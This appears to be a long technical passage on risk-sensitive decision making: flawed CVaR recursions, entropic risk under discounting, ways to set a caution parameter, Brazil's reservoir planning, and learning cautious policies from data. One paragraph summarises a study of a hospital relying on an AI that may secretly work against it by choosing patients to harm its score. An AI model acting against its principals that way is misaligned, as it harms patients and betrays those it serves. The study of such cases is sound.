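In 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone published a method that seemed to optimise static CVaR efficiently. They added one number to the state, the risk level, which is the fraction of outcomes from that point on that belong to the tail. In the repair example, the risk level starts at 5%. It becomes 100% after a repair, because every day with a repair is in the tail, and 0% after no repair.

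Their method builds on a formula by Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler, which is correct for a fixed policy:

CVaR at level α = min over shares ζ of Σ ζ(s) × [ CVaR from state s at level αζ(s)/p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the probability of next state s, and ζ(s) is the share of the tail that passes through it. The shares add up to 1, and no level may exceed 1. Chow and colleagues inserted the best action for each state and risk level into this formula. The result was attractive because risk levels lie between 0 and 1, so a small grid covers them, while accumulated rewards have no natural limits. One table also seemed to give the best policy for every α. Other researchers widely adopted the method for problems such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

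Eight years later, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proved that the method can give a wrong answer however fine the grid is. The counterexample has a single decision. A fair coin puts the agent in state 1 or state 2. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The goal is to maximise CVaR at α = 50%.

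If the agent's policy is to gamble, the worst half of its outcomes consists of a 20% chance of -50 and a 30% chance of 10, which average -14. If its policy is to take the 0, the worst half is all zeros, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

The recursion gives a different figure. Let ζ be the share of the tail that comes from state 1. The risk level there is 0.5ζ/0.5, which is also ζ, and the recursion picks the better action separately for each value:

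| Share ζ | CVaR of the gamble at level ζ | Better action in state 1 | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | -50 | take 0 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | either | 4 |
| 0.8 | 25 | gamble | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | gamble | 40 |

The combined value is ζ times the better score in state 1, plus (1 - ζ) × 10. Its minimum over all shares is 4, which no policy can achieve.

*Risk-Aware Markov Decision Processes* (Huang, 2026) describes the recursion as a game between the agent and an adversary who divides the tail among the states. The recursion's mistake is to let the adversary move first, so the agent can decide whether to gamble after seeing the division. In reality, the agent must commit to a policy before its worst outcomes determine where the tail falls. Moving second can only help the agent, so the recursion may overstate the CVaR but never understates it.

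For a fixed policy the agent has no choices to make, so the order doesn't matter and the formula is exact. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed. They found a more serious error in a similar recursion for EVaR, which can be wrong even for a fixed policy. The corresponding method for VaR is correct because its formula takes a *maximum* over the risk levels, and swapping the order of two maximisations doesn't change the result.

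In the two-action example the recursion gets the value wrong, but a tie leaves the choice of action open. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) analyses another example from Hau and colleagues, in which the recursion picks the wrong action. The agent again starts at α = 50% and moves to one of two states with equal probability. In one of them it has three actions, and the third is best. The recursion divides the tail in proportion to the probabilities, so the risk level stays at 50%, where its table gives the second action. But if the agent takes that action, the worst half of its outcomes all come from this state, so the level should have been 100%. At 100% the table gives the first action. No risk level is consistent with both the table and the outcomes of following it.

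The same example shows that a single table can't work for all degrees of caution. Godbout and Durand showed that the best policies for α = 25%, 50% and 75% all reach this state with a risk level of 50% but must then take the second, third and first action respectively. They recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

### Keeping a running total

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a sound method in 2011, four years before the flawed one. It includes the reward collected so far in the state and uses the formula for CVaR as the maximum, over targets z, of z minus 1/α times the average shortfall below z.

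For a fixed target z, the best policy has the smallest average shortfall below z. Because this is an ordinary average, standard dynamic programming can find the policy as long as the state includes the running total. The planner repeats this for different targets and keeps the best result. Choosing the policy and choosing z are both maximisations, so the problem with the order of play doesn't arise.

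For the day with a possible repair, we set z = 80. After a repair the total is -500, and the corridor brings it to -420, a shortfall of 500. The yard's average shortfall is 0.99 × 480 + 0.01 × 1,580 = 491, so the robot should take the yard. Without a repair, the corridor has no shortfall and the yard has an average shortfall of 10.8, so the robot should take the corridor. The average shortfall over all days is 0.05 × 491 = 24.55, and the formula gives 80 - 24.55/0.05 = -411, the best score in the table of four policies.

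Tracking the running total of rewards makes the state space much larger. If rewards are a few small whole numbers, the planner can list every total. If they vary finely, it has to round them to a grid, which adds error. Marthe and colleagues note that such algorithms need far more computation in practice. Huang still lists as an open question how well an agent can do on CVaR if its policy depends only on the current state.

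With EVaR, the planner doesn't have to track the running total. Because EVaR is a maximum over β of entropic risk minus a penalty, the planner can run the exponential recursion for many values of β and keep the policy with the best result. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues found a way to plan for all values of β at once, and they use the EVaR policy as a substitute for the one that maximises VaR or CVaR. The EVaR policy needs no memory, but EVaR is more cautious than VaR or CVaR.

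### Discounting changes the degree of caution

Discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ a little below 1, interferes with the exponential recursion. If G is the return from step t onwards, it contributes γ^t × G to the discounted total, and its effect on the utility is

exp(-β × γ^t × G) = exp(-(βγ^t) × G)

An agent with caution β for the whole discounted total must therefore act at step t as if its caution were βγ^t. Discounting shrinks later gambles, and exponential utility is closer to neutral about small gambles.

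Suppose the robot makes endless independent trips, the owner replaces it after every wreck, γ is 0.95 and β is 0.002. The corridor is the better choice while the robot's current caution is above about 0.00101. The robot should therefore take the corridor for the first 14 trips and the yard from then on, even though neither the yard nor the robot has changed. If the owner restarted the calculation at the fifteenth trip with β = 0.002, the robot would go back to the corridor for another 14 trips.

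The planner can still work backwards if it uses the risk parameter βγ^t at step t, as Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel showed in 1987. But it can no longer use a single rule for all steps, because the best action depends on the step as well as the state. For a process that never ends, the planner can use a risk-neutral policy from some distant step onwards, where βγ^t is close to zero, and work backwards from there.

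Nesting restores the single rule. The nested version keeps β fixed and discounts the score of the next state:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) - (γ/β) ln Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(-βV(s′)) ]

Mortensen and Talebi study this form. Under it, the robot takes the corridor on every trip, however far in the future. Nesting gives the yard a lower score than scoring the discounted total does. At β = 0.002, always using the yard is worth about 1,560 points when the planner scores the total, but only about 1,230 under nesting. Always using the corridor is worth 1,600 under both.

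Without discounting, the nested and static versions of entropic risk are identical, so a designer can use either formula. With discounting, the choice depends on the designer's goal. If the owner cares about the present value of all future trips, fading caution is correct, even though it looks strange. If γ mainly keeps an endless sum finite, it is hard to justify letting it weaken the robot's caution about wrecks, and the nested version or a fixed number of undiscounted steps makes more sense.

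### Opponents and exact answers

The exponential recursion also works in turn-based stochastic games, where the agent chooses the action in some states and an opponent, who wants the agent's score to be as low as possible, chooses in the others. The planner takes the minimum of v over actions in the agent's states and the maximum in the opponent's. Baier and colleagues proved a guarantee that the CVaR recursion lacks: both sides have a best strategy consisting of one fixed action per state, and it doesn't matter which side commits first.

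Computing the score exactly is hard because it can be irrational, even in simple cases. With β = 1 and base 2, an equal chance of 0 or 1 has a score of log₂(4/3), or about 0.415. Complexity theorists therefore study the threshold problem of deciding whether the best score is at least some number t. An approximation is enough to decide this unless the best score is extremely close to t. In that case, a computer may keep calculating digits without ever determining whether the two numbers are equal or only very close.

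The difficulty depends on the numbers in the problem:

| Numbers in the problem | One decision-maker | Two opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Small whole-number rewards, small fractions for β and t, powers of a fraction such as 2 | Polynomial time | NP and coNP |
| Any fractions, powers of a fraction | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Fractions for rewards, probabilities and t, powers of e | Exponential time | Exponential time |

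Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in both NP and coNP has short proofs of "yes" and "no" answers that a computer can check quickly, though finding them may be slow. PSPACE contains the problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time.

Baier and colleagues proved the results for powers of a fraction. For powers of e, they showed only that an algorithm exists assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti (2025), in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, removed that assumption for any fixed β that solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, which includes every fraction.

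Their method relies on what they call a root barrier. When a polynomial with whole-number coefficients is evaluated at e, known results in number theory give a minimum distance between any nonzero result and zero, which a computer can work out from the polynomial's degree and coefficients. The computer then calculates the value to within half that distance. If the calculated value is no more than half the distance from zero, the true value is zero. Otherwise, its sign is certain. The journal version of November 2026 gives an exponential-time bound for the threshold problem. In *Finding Equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025) had credited the same two researchers with a triple-exponential bound.

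Few robot builders will need an exact answer. For a single decision-maker, Baier and colleagues showed that a computer can approximate the best score in time polynomial in the size of the model, the number of digits and the magnitude of the rewards. The exact results matter mainly for formal verification, where a program must prove that a system meets a stated limit.

The difficulty is different when there are several players, each with their own goals. In a game from Brice and colleagues, two players can each stop the play and get 0, or let it continue. If both continue, a third player tosses a coin that gives 1 point to one of them and takes 1 point from the other. Players who care only about their average are willing to continue, because the toss averages 0. A player with β = 1 values the toss at -0.43, and so stops.

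An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Brice and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such game, whether it has an equilibrium that keeps each player's entropic score within given limits. The same is true when all players maximise their plain average, so caution isn't the cause. The question becomes decidable, though NP-complete, if each player considers only the worst or only the best outcome that has any chance of happening.

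## Setting the degree of caution and measuring what it costs

Planning with a risk measure requires someone to first choose a parameter, such as β or α, that means little to most owners. An owner who can't say whether β should be 0.001 or 0.01 may still know whether she would give up 9 points a trip to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Showing her what each policy gives up and what risk it avoids therefore helps before settling on a parameter.

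### The frontier and its prices

To draw a risk-return frontier, the designer calculates two numbers for each policy, its average return and some measure of the tail of its returns, and plots one against the other. The designer then removes any policy that another policy beats on one number and at least matches on the other. The remaining policies form the frontier.

The robot that can turn round at the blind crossing has three sensible policies:

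| Policy | Average return | Chance of a wreck | 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive through the yard | 89 | 1% | -120 |
| Enter the yard, turn round if a forklift is there | 87.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Always take the corridor | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The corridor averages 9 points a trip less than the yard, a loss of about 10%, or 900 points for each wreck avoided. The averages already include the model's -1,000 for each wreck, so the corridor is worth the loss only if the owner thinks a wreck is at least 900 points worse than that. Turning round avoids the same wrecks with a loss of 1.5 points a trip, or 150 points per wreck.

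If we measure the tail by the chance of a wreck, the corridor isn't on the frontier, because turning round is just as safe and has a higher average. If we use 5% CVaR instead, all three policies are on the frontier. Moving from the first policy to turning round raises CVaR by 170 points and lowers the average by 1.5, which is less than a hundredth of a point of average for each point of CVaR. Moving on to the corridor raises CVaR by another 30 points and lowers the average by another 7.5, which is a quarter of a point for each point of CVaR. An owner willing to give up a tenth of a point of average for each point of CVaR should stop at turning round.

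These estimates of how much caution lowers the average return assume that the probabilities are known. To measure the reduction on real trips, the owner would need about 590 crossings before a 9-point difference in the average was twice its standard error, because returns from the yard have a standard deviation of 109 points. About six of those crossings would end in a wreck. A simulator could measure the reduction without real wrecks, provided its collision rate is right.

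The robot's frontier is unusual because one policy removes the disaster with almost no sacrifice. On some frontiers, each further gain in safety requires the same sacrifice as the last. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers a designer, such as a hospital, that lets an AI system choose which patients receive a risky treatment without knowing whether the system is working for or against the designer. Treating a patient who benefits scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores -1, and not treating scores 0. Suppose 70% of a group would benefit. Treating everyone scores 0.4 per patient, regardless of the AI's goals. If the hospital lets the AI pick 70% of the group to treat, the score is 0.7 with the best possible choices and 0.1 with the worst. The best case improves by 0.3 and the worst case falls by 0.3, and this one-for-one trade holds in every group if nothing limits how much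 the AI's data could reveal about each patient. The designer should then ignore the AI if it puts more than half the weight on the worst case, and rely on the AI fully if it puts less than half. Restricting the AI's data can make the best case improve by more than the worst case falls. The designer should then rely on the AI first in groups where the chance of benefit is closest to 50%.

### Asking the owner about a gamble

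When a planner needs a single β, the most direct method is to ask the owner about a simpler gamble and calculate the β that her answer implies. *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes Ronald Howard's version. The owner imagines an even chance of winning r points or losing r/2, and says how large r can get before she would rather not play. That r is approximately her risk tolerance, which is 1/β.

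For exponential utility, the exact relation is β = 0.962/r, so the shortcut is only about 4% off. If an owner choosing between Plans A and B stops at r = 1,000, her β is about 0.00096 and the robot goes through the yard. If she stops at 900, β is about 0.00107 and the robot takes the corridor. Few people could say with confidence whether their own answer is 900 or 1,000.

The stakes in the question should be close to those in the real decision. People often refuse small bets, though Rabin's theorem shows that a sensible attitude to large bets would have them accept these. An owner who stops accepting bets at an even chance of winning 20 or losing 10 would get a β of 0.048, at which Plan A scores about -904. The interviewer should therefore show her what her answer implies for the robot and let her revise it.

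### Rules based on a company's accounts

Howard also looked for a way to set a company's risk tolerance without a long interview. In *Decision Analysis* (1988), he related it to the company's financial measures. *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion* (Bickel, 2006) gives the underlying data, which came from three oil and chemical companies that Howard had studied in the mid-1970s. Their risk tolerances were $150 million, $1 billion and $2 billion, each about a sixth of the book value of the company's equity. Howard's associates McNamee and Celona suggested a fifth of the equity's market value instead. For an oil company's exploration unit, Walls and colleagues proposed a quarter of the annual exploration budget.

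A delivery company with a book value of 6,000 points would have a risk tolerance of 1,000 under Howard's rule, and so a β of 0.001. But the rules disagree badly when Bickel applies them to the 2005 accounts of three oil companies:

| Risk tolerance, $ billions | Quarter of exploration spending | Sixth of book value | Fifth of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil | 0.241 | 18.5 | 70.4 |
| ChevronTexaco | 0.186 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
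| ConocoPhillips | 0.165 | 8.8 | 16.2 |

With the smallest of its three figures, ExxonMobil would refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing more than $167 million, however large the possible gain. With the largest, the limit would be about $49 billion. The exploration rule is not quite comparable with the other two because it applies to one unit rather than a whole company. The other two rules give different figures because Howard's companies had market values below their book values, while ExxonMobil's market value was more than three times its book value.

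Smith argues that even the larger figures are usually too cautious, because a company should act for its shareholders and each of them bears only a small part of any loss. Suppose a shareholder with a personal risk tolerance of $100,000 owns $10,000 of stock in a company worth $10 billion. She owns a millionth of the company, so she would want it to act with a risk tolerance of $100 billion, ten times its value. Smith concludes that a company's risk tolerance should be at least its full value if its shareholders have no more than 5% of their wealth in it. Howard's one-sixth would suit a manager whose entire wealth is in the company and whose personal tolerance is a sixth of that wealth. Smith notes that such a manager has a legal duty to set that interest aside.

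Another defence of the lower figures is that big losses bring extra costs, such as bankruptcy, expensive borrowing and lost customers. Bickel estimated how much caution these costs could justify. Financial distress and expensive outside finance justified relatively little, and conflicts between managers and shareholders only partly supported the published rules. Bickel regards a company's utility function as a shortcut for consequences left out of the model. If the designer can include those consequences, such as the deliveries lost when a robot is wrecked, the designer should need the shortcut less, or not at all.

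### Scaling β to the returns

Accounts are no help when the rewards are points that a programmer made up. Jonnalagadda and colleagues calculate β from the returns themselves. They first run a risk-neutral policy to estimate the mean and variance of its return, then set

β = ρ × |mean| / variance

Here ρ on its own is a chosen preference, not the entropic score ρ(X). If positive values mean caution, it ranges from 0 (risk-neutral) to 1 (most cautious). For Plan A, the formula gives β = 89/11,979 × ρ, or about 0.0074ρ. The robot switches to Plan B when ρ reaches about 0.14.

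The formula makes the variance penalty, (β/2) × variance, equal to ρ/2 times the size of the mean, so at ρ = 1 the penalty is half the size of the mean. It also adjusts β to the reward scale. Multiplying all rewards by 100 divides β by 100, which avoids the error of using a β set for one scale on another.

The penalty describes the true score only when the later terms of the expansion are small. Jonnalagadda and colleagues therefore estimate the third and fourth terms and compare them with the variance term. For Plan A, the results depend heavily on ρ:

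| ρ | β | Variance term | Third term | Fourth term | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.001 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 0.0074 | 44.5 | 119 | 233 | -384 |

The third term overtakes the variance term at a ρ of about 0.37. Above that, a setting that looks moderate on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the robot extremely cautious. Jonnalagadda and colleagues acknowledge that keeping ρ below 1 doesn't guarantee that the variance term dominates, and they derive stricter conditions that do guarantee it. However, the version based on the worst possible range of returns can allow only very small values of β over long horizons. In one of their tests, a grid world with a cliff, β = 0.01 corresponded to a ρ of about 0.6.

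The rule also has some odd effects. If the owner received a subsidy of 911 points a trip, the mean would rise from 89 to 1,000 and β would become about 11 times as large, although a sure amount shouldn't affect an exponential-utility agent's choices. If a wreck returned -1,900 instead of -1,000, β would fall from 0.0074ρ to 0.0020ρ, so a more dangerous yard leads to a smaller β. And 100 recorded trips through the yard have a 37% chance of including no wreck, in which case the estimated variance would be zero and the rule couldn't set β. The rule is reasonable for choosing a range of β to try, but it shouldn't determine the final value.

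### Working back from a limit on disasters

Some owners can state the limit they want, such as no more than a 0.1% chance of a return of -500 or less. The exponential bound used for EVaR turns this into a condition on β. The chance of returning T or less is at most δ if

ρ(X) ≥ T + ln(1/δ)/β

With T = -500 and δ = 0.001, a policy needs a score of 2,954 at β = 0.002, which is impossible. At β = 0.012 it needs 76, and turning round at the crossing passes with a score of 84. The smallest β at which this policy passes is about 0.0118. Always driving through the yard fails at every β, as it should, because its true chance of a wreck is 1%.

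This β is a tool for proving that a policy meets the limit, and it doesn't necessarily describe the owner's attitude to risk. The planner would have chosen to turn round at β = 0.002 as well. If the designer kept β = 0.012 for a robot that couldn't turn round, Plan A would score -616, so the robot would accept a guaranteed loss of 600 points to avoid the yard. When the planner can calculate the probability of a disaster directly, it should do that instead of using the bound.

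### Computing the whole menu of policies

All these methods set β first and then find a policy. The algorithm that Marthe and colleagues use plans for every β at once. It lists all the policies that are best for some β, and the owner then chooses one.

The list is finite because the ranking of two policies can reverse only finitely many times as β changes. At a given β, the better policy is the one with the smaller average of exp(-βX). The difference between the two averages is a sum of terms a × exp(-βx), one for each possible return x. A sum of n such terms can equal zero for at most n - 1 values of β, unless it is always zero. With finitely many policies, the values of β therefore divide into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. Marthe and colleagues call the boundaries "breakpoints" and the full list the "optimality front".

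The robot at the blind crossing has two breakpoints:

| β | Best policy |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.00024 | Always drive through the yard |
| 0.00024 to 0.027 | Enter the yard, turn round if a forklift is there |
| Above 0.027 | Always take the corridor |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than 100 times its lower end. Any answer to Howard's question between about 36 and 4,000 points leads to the same policy, so the owner who couldn't choose between 900 and 1,000 can use either.

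Only the action at the crossing changes at the first breakpoint, and only the action at the depot changes at the second. Marthe and colleagues proved that if the rewards are drawn at random from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 each breakpoint changes the action in exactly one state at one step. The owner can therefore see what each increase in caution does.

The obvious way to find the breakpoints is to solve the problem for thousands of closely spaced values of β, but most of those calculations would give the same policy again. The algorithm avoids much of this work as follows:

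1. It starts at the last step and works backwards, storing the whole distribution of future returns for each state and each interval of β found so far.
2. At a given β, it scores every action and measures the best action's lead over the runner-up.
3. It divides that lead by the range of possible returns. The best action can't change while β moves by less than this fraction of its value, so the algorithm jumps that far.
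4. Near a breakpoint the lead shrinks, and the jumps shrink with it. The algorithm then moves in small fixed steps until the best action changes.

For example, with β = 0.01, when the robot meets a forklift, turning round scores 50 and driving on scores -678. Turning round leads by 728 points and the range is 1,100, so it must remain the better action for any β within 66% of 0.01, from about 0.0034 to 0.0166. In a test with two actions, the algorithm needed 22 evaluations, while an evenly spaced grid needed 800. The algorithm could still miss an interval narrower than its smallest step.

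The number of breakpoints could in theory grow exponentially with the number of states and steps, but it was much smaller in the experiments. For single decisions with random outcomes, the average number rose only from 1.25 to 2.36 as the number of actions rose from 5 to 50.

Once the front is complete, the algorithm has the distribution of returns for each policy on it, so it can rank those policies by the chance of a loss, VaR, CVaR or any other measure the owner cares about without solving the problem again. However, the best possible policy for one of those measures may have to take past rewards into account, which no policy on the front does.

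### What the front achieved in a shop

Marthe and colleagues tested the method on a shop that can hold 10 items and trades for 10 periods. Demand in each period is random, with an average of five items. Each sale brings in 4, storing an item costs 1, and an order costs 3 plus 2 per item. The front contained 20 policies. The next table gives the number of runs in a million that end at or below a given share of the best possible average return:

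| Share of the best average | Risk-neutral policy | Best policy on the front | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 111 | 12.6 | 0.63 |
| 33% | 424 | 84 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 5,730 | 3,260 | 785 |
| 75% | 97,700 | 87,800 | 44,700 |

The front made the worst runs about nine times rarer but reduced the mildest shortfalls by only a tenth. Remembering the running total made the worst runs another 20 times rarer. This gap is large because the shop's income varies in every period, so a manager who knows how far the total is above the danger level can order much more sensibly.

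CVaR, the average of the worst 5% of runs, improved modestly, from 31.45 under the risk-neutral policy to 32.54 under the best policy on the front, a rise of 3.5%. Nested CVaR was designed for caution, but it led to a policy that scored only 30.00 on the same measure, below the risk-neutral policy.

Marthe and colleagues don't report the average return of the policies they selected, so we don't know how much average return, if any, those policies gave up for these gains. The closest figure is the average over the worse half of runs, which rose from 44.74 to 45.03, but a cautious policy would normally lose return in the better half. Anyone who runs the method can calculate the overall average from the stored distributions, and should publish it with the tail results.

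The loss in average return is at most the risk-neutral policy's risk premium at the chosen β. This is because a policy's entropic score can't exceed its average return, and the best policy at that β scores at least as well as the risk-neutral policy. For the robot, turning round is a best policy at the first breakpoint. There, the risk premium for always driving through the yard is about 1.6 points, and turning round lowers the average return by 1.5.

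Too much caution can also stop a system from doing its task. In a second test, an agent had to walk past a cliff to reach a goal, while random slips sometimes changed its direction. At moderate caution, it took a longer path away from the edge. At β = 10, with returns between about -0.5 and 1, it stayed away from the cliff and didn't try to reach the goal.

### Brazil's reservoirs

Brazil uses CVaR to help decide how much water to keep behind its hydroelectric dams. Running thermal plants adds fuel costs but saves water for a possible drought. According to Canal Solar (2026), three computer models, Newave, Decomp and Dessem, calculate electricity prices from reservoir levels, rain forecasts, demand and other data. CVaR gives more weight to the driest scenarios, so the thermal plants run more. A separate parameter, VMinOp, sets minimum storage levels.

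The current setting, CVaR (15,40), defines the tail as the worst 15% of scenarios. It puts a 40% weight on the average cost in that tail and 60% on the average cost over all scenarios. The planner therefore accepts up to 0.67 units more average cost for each unit of improvement in the tail average. The same setting would send the robot down the corridor even if it could turn round, since turning round scores 72.5 and the corridor scores 80.

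Brazil has used this pair since January 2025, when planners moved to a new version of Newave. The CMSE (2026), the government committee that monitors the power supply, describes this pair as equivalent to CVaR (25,35) in the older representation of the reservoirs. The two pairs aren't equivalent in general. Plan A, for example, scores 64 under the new pair and 77 under the old one. Changing the model can therefore require a new setting to keep the same degree of caution.

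The committee looked for the pair with the lowest cost of thermal generation among those at least about as cautious as the existing model. According to CMSE (2025), that pair was (15,40). This is a sensible way to pick a point on a frontier, but it doesn't test whether the existing level of caution is worth its cost.

Critics concentrated on that gap. Miguel (2025) cited grid operator figures suggesting that keeping the pair could add up to R$5.5 billion to operating costs and 3% to tariffs. He also noted that the price of electricity for delivery the following year had risen from R$169 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to R$237 in 2025. This is weak evidence, since the planning model changed at the same time and many other things affect prices. Miguel also objected that the calibration relied on crises such as 2021, when reservoirs were at 23.1% of capacity, although they were at about 69% when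 he wrote. This objection is less convincing, because a setting meant for droughts has to be tested on droughts, and the models already account for current reservoir levels.

In a consultation held from February to April 2026, the energy company Comerc (2026) made the stronger argument that the method left a decision with large economic effects to subjective judgement. It asked for a criterion tied directly to reservoir levels, a comparison of costs with benefits, and clearer definitions of "risk perception" and "level of risk aversion", including how each relates to the parameters. In its calibration report, CT PMO/PLD (2026), the technical committee responsible for the models, checks the results against a reference curve for storage, but this doesn't show how much a given reduction in the risk of shortages is worth.

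Other critics linked the setting to cuts in renewable generation. CT PMO/PLD replied that those cuts happen when the system can't absorb all the power, and that risk aversion mainly affects the value the models assign to stored water.

The CMSE's main evidence for the setting is a sharp fall in system service charges. These charges cover, among other things, plants that the operator runs for security although they weren't in the models' schedule. This suggests that the level of caution set in the models is now close to that of the people running the grid. The fall doesn't show that electricity costs less overall, because the cost may have moved from the charges into the energy price. Reservoir storage looked comfortable in any case. The forecast in the committee's minutes, CMSE (2026), was that reservoirs would be between 52.3% and 60.9% full at the end of November 2026, though some in the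 south would remain low if conditions were poor.

### Whose caution counts

The right setting also depends on whose attitude to risk the system should follow. Under Smith's argument, a delivery company worth 6,000 points should have a risk tolerance of at least 6,000, which means a β of no more than 0.00017. That is below the robot's first breakpoint, so the robot would drive on when it met a forklift, accepting a 4% chance of a collision. This may suit well-diversified shareholders, but Smith's calculation counts only what shareholders receive and so leaves out any harm to the forklift driver.

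*Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) argues that no risk attitude is correct for everyone, so a system's risk attitude should match that of the person or organisation whose decision it is. That requires access to the attitude built into the system, which users seldom have. In one example, an AI system recommended a surgical test for a patient with a slightly unclear mammogram and a negative needle biopsy. The patient, who knew her own health and family history, consulted another doctor and declined the test. Twenty-five years later she was free of cancer.

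One good outcome doesn't prove that she decided correctly, and she had different information from the system as well as a different attitude to risk. But the case shows that "more cautious" can be ambiguous. Surgery reduces the risk of a missed cancer but adds risks of infection and a painful recovery. Somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is for the patient before a single caution setting can be used to choose between them.

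The right attitude to risk can also change while a system is in use. A racing skipper may want to take more risk after falling behind, and a military commander may want to delay an automatic counterattack to leave time for diplomacy. Paté-Cornell therefore wants commanders to be able to stop such systems.

She imagines a knob in self-driving cars that would let passengers set their own level of risk aversion, and notes the liability problem if a car crashed while the knob was set to high risk. The knob would also let passengers choose the risk for pedestrians and other drivers, so the designer or a regulator would at least have to limit its range.

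## Learning a cautious policy from data

A planner given the yard's 1% collision rate can calculate every policy's score exactly, but a robot learning from its own trips, or from a log of past ones, has only the outcomes those trips contained. A cautious score is harder to learn than an average because it depends most on the outcomes that are rarest in the data. A few crossings are enough to estimate how long a collision-free trip takes, but the robot needs 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

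### A hundred crossings without a wreck

The obvious way to estimate an entropic score is to put the recorded returns x₁ to x_N into the formula in place of the true distribution:

estimated score = -(1/β) ln [ (1/N) Σ exp(-βxᵢ) ]

Statisticians call this the plug-in estimate. For 100 trips under Plan A, it depends only on the number of wrecks:

| Wrecks in 100 crossings | Probability | Average return | Score at β = 0.002 | Score at β = 0.005 |
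|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 89 | 61.4 | -147 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 78 | 25.6 | -254 |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 67 or less | -7.9 or less | -324 or less |

In the 37% of records without a wreck, the yard scores 100 no matter how cautious the owner is, so the robot prefers it to the corridor.

The average return is also too high in those records, but its errors cancel out over many records, giving the correct average of 89. Estimates of the entropic score remain too high on average. At β = 0.005 they average about -91, 55 points above the true score of -147. At β = 0.002 the bias is only 1.3 points. The bias arises because the logarithm compresses large values, so records with several wrecks pull the average estimate down by less than wreck-free records push it up.

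Choosing between options makes this worse. Suppose there are ten routes through the yard, all as dangerous as Plan A, and the robot has crossed by each of them 100 times. The chance that at least one route has a clean record is 99%, and the robot will pick that route and value it at 100. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

### Correcting the estimate

Sadana and colleagues proposed a correction that measures the bias on an artificial copy of the problem. In terms of gains, it works like this:

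1. Fit a distribution to the N recorded returns and calculate its exact entropic score.
2. Draw N artificial returns from that distribution and calculate their plug-in score. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the median gap between the plug-in scores and the exact one.
4. Lower the original estimate by that gap.

They fit a mixture of normal distributions, for which the exact score has a simple formula. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a mixture, corrected too little because the sample had too few extreme losses and the fitted mixture reproduced that shortage. They got better results by splitting the data into groups, calculating the entropic risk of each group, and adjusting the mixture until the risks of artificial groups drawn from it varied in the same way. A faster method fits the mixture to the worst loss in each group, but it tends to overcorrect.

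In one example, a company with β = 3 chooses between three projects whose losses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity. Even with 10,000 samples, most existing estimators favoured the riskiest project, while the corrected estimates favoured the safest.

In the insurance test, an insurer with β = 2 set a premium and a level of cover for each of five households, which were all more cautious than the insurer and had correlated losses averaging 4.5. The insurer saw only a sample of past losses, so it allowed for each recorded scenario being worse by up to some safety margin. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose such a margin, tests each candidate on held-back data. It set the margin too low because the held-back data also understated the risk. With the correction, the insurer chose a larger margin and charged higher premiums. Its risk on a million fresh scenarios was close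 to that of an insurer who had chosen the margin using the test data. Across 100 repetitions, the corrected methods consistently did better than ordinary cross-validation, although they overstated the insurer's risk when the households' losses were nearly independent.

For the loss distribution in this test, entropic risk is infinite when β exceeds about 2.2, and four of the five households have a higher β. Their estimated risk is finite only because a finite record has a largest loss, so the premium they will accept depends partly on the record's length.

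The correction can't help if the robot's data contains no wrecks. If all 100 recorded returns are 100, any distribution fitted to them gives 100 with certainty, so the estimated bias is zero. The owner then needs information from outside the data, such as a collision rate from similar yards.

### Weighting whole runs

Most learning algorithms improve a policy while they collect data. In a policy gradient method, the policy has adjustable parameters, such as the robot's probability of choosing the yard. The algorithm runs the policy many times and then changes the parameters to make the actions from better runs more likely. For exponential utility, the direction of the change is

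-(1/β) × average over runs of [ exp(-β × return) × ∇ ln(probability of the actions taken) ]

where ∇ gives the change in the parameters that raises the probability fastest. Because of the minus sign, each run makes its own actions less likely, and the runs with the lowest returns do so most strongly.

At β = 0.002, a clean crossing has a weight of 0.819, a corridor trip 0.852 and a wreck 7.39. Crossings, including wrecks, average 0.884, slightly more than the corridor, so with enough data the robot learns to avoid the yard. But in a batch without a wreck, crossings have the lower weight, and the robot becomes more likely to choose the yard. At β = 0.005, one wreck counts as much as 245 clean crossings, so the policy takes many small steps towards the yard and an occasional very large step away from it. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, note that this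 gradient estimate is unbiased but often numerically unstable.

### Learning one step at a time

Q-learning avoids waiting for whole runs. It stores a value for every action in every state and updates that value after each step. In the exponential version, the stored value Z(s, a) estimates the average of exp(-β × remaining return), and the update is

Z(s, a) ← Z(s, a) + step size × [ exp(-βr) × min over a′ of Z(s′, a′) - Z(s, a) ]

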